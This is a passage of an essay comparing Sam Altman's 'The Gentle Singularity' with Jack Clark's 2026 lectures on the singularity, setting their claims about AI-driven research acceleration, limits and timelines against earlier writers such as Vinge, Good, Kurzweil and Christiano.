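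Altman's podcast remark is too short to analyse, but *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) sets out a fuller argument. The best 2026 statement to compare with it is a lecture that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. In his introduction to the text, Clark says it is evident that the world is in the early stages of the singularity (*Import AI 477*, 2026). The table also draws on a talk he gave in Oxford in May.

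| Question | Altman, 2025 | Clark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves? | AI, scientific output, and the supply of robots and data centres | AI and science as a whole |
| What improves it? | Researchers using AI, growing investment, and later robots that build robots | Discoveries made with AI, which improve the technology and infrastructure that AI needs |
| What limits the pace? | Making the first million robots by ordinary means; the cost of electricity | Computing infrastructure; people's ability to supervise fast research |
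| What by when? | AI with new insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks perhaps in 2027, abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s | AI that could develop its own successors by the end of 2028 |

Altman's feedback loop begins with an early form of automated AI research and later expands to include chips and factories. He called the early form a "larval version" of self-improvement because people still used the tools to build the next system. His first dated prediction came true when AI began to solve famous mathematical problems in 2026. This only weakly supports a gentle transition, since Kokotajlo's much more abrupt scenario also includes AI discoveries along the way.

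The essay is less clear about speed. Altman described progress as a single smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But he also suggested that AI might do a decade of research in a year, or even a month. That speedup would greatly shorten the doubling time, so progress would no longer be exponential, however smooth the curve looked. He also wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, but predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. A forecaster past the event horizon in Vinge's sense should be much less confident about daily life.

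Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual change with an unmistakable break in Kurzweil's version, but such a break is closer to Vinge's version. Like Altman, Kurzweil expects a smooth curve and a slow merger of humans with machines. He is the closest of the earlier writers to Altman on speed, although Altman relies much more on AI that speeds up AI research.

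Clark's claim depends on a loose definition. Kahn reports that Clark quoted Vinge as defining the singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science so much that people struggle to keep up. Vinge's own condition was stricter, because he required minds that out-think people. By Clark's definition, the mathematics of 2026 is reasonable evidence that such a speed-up has begun, at least in that field. By Good's definition, the important date is when AI can create its successors. Clark said in Oxford that this could happen by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026).

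He also asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself. Hanson asked the same question about uploads. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), Sandberg concluded from a wide range of growth models that extremely rapid growth is likely once skilled minds become cheap to copy. Clark's economic figures are modest by comparison. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030.

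That is a rise of 43% in four years, or 9.4% a year. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is about half the rate that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires for the whole world.
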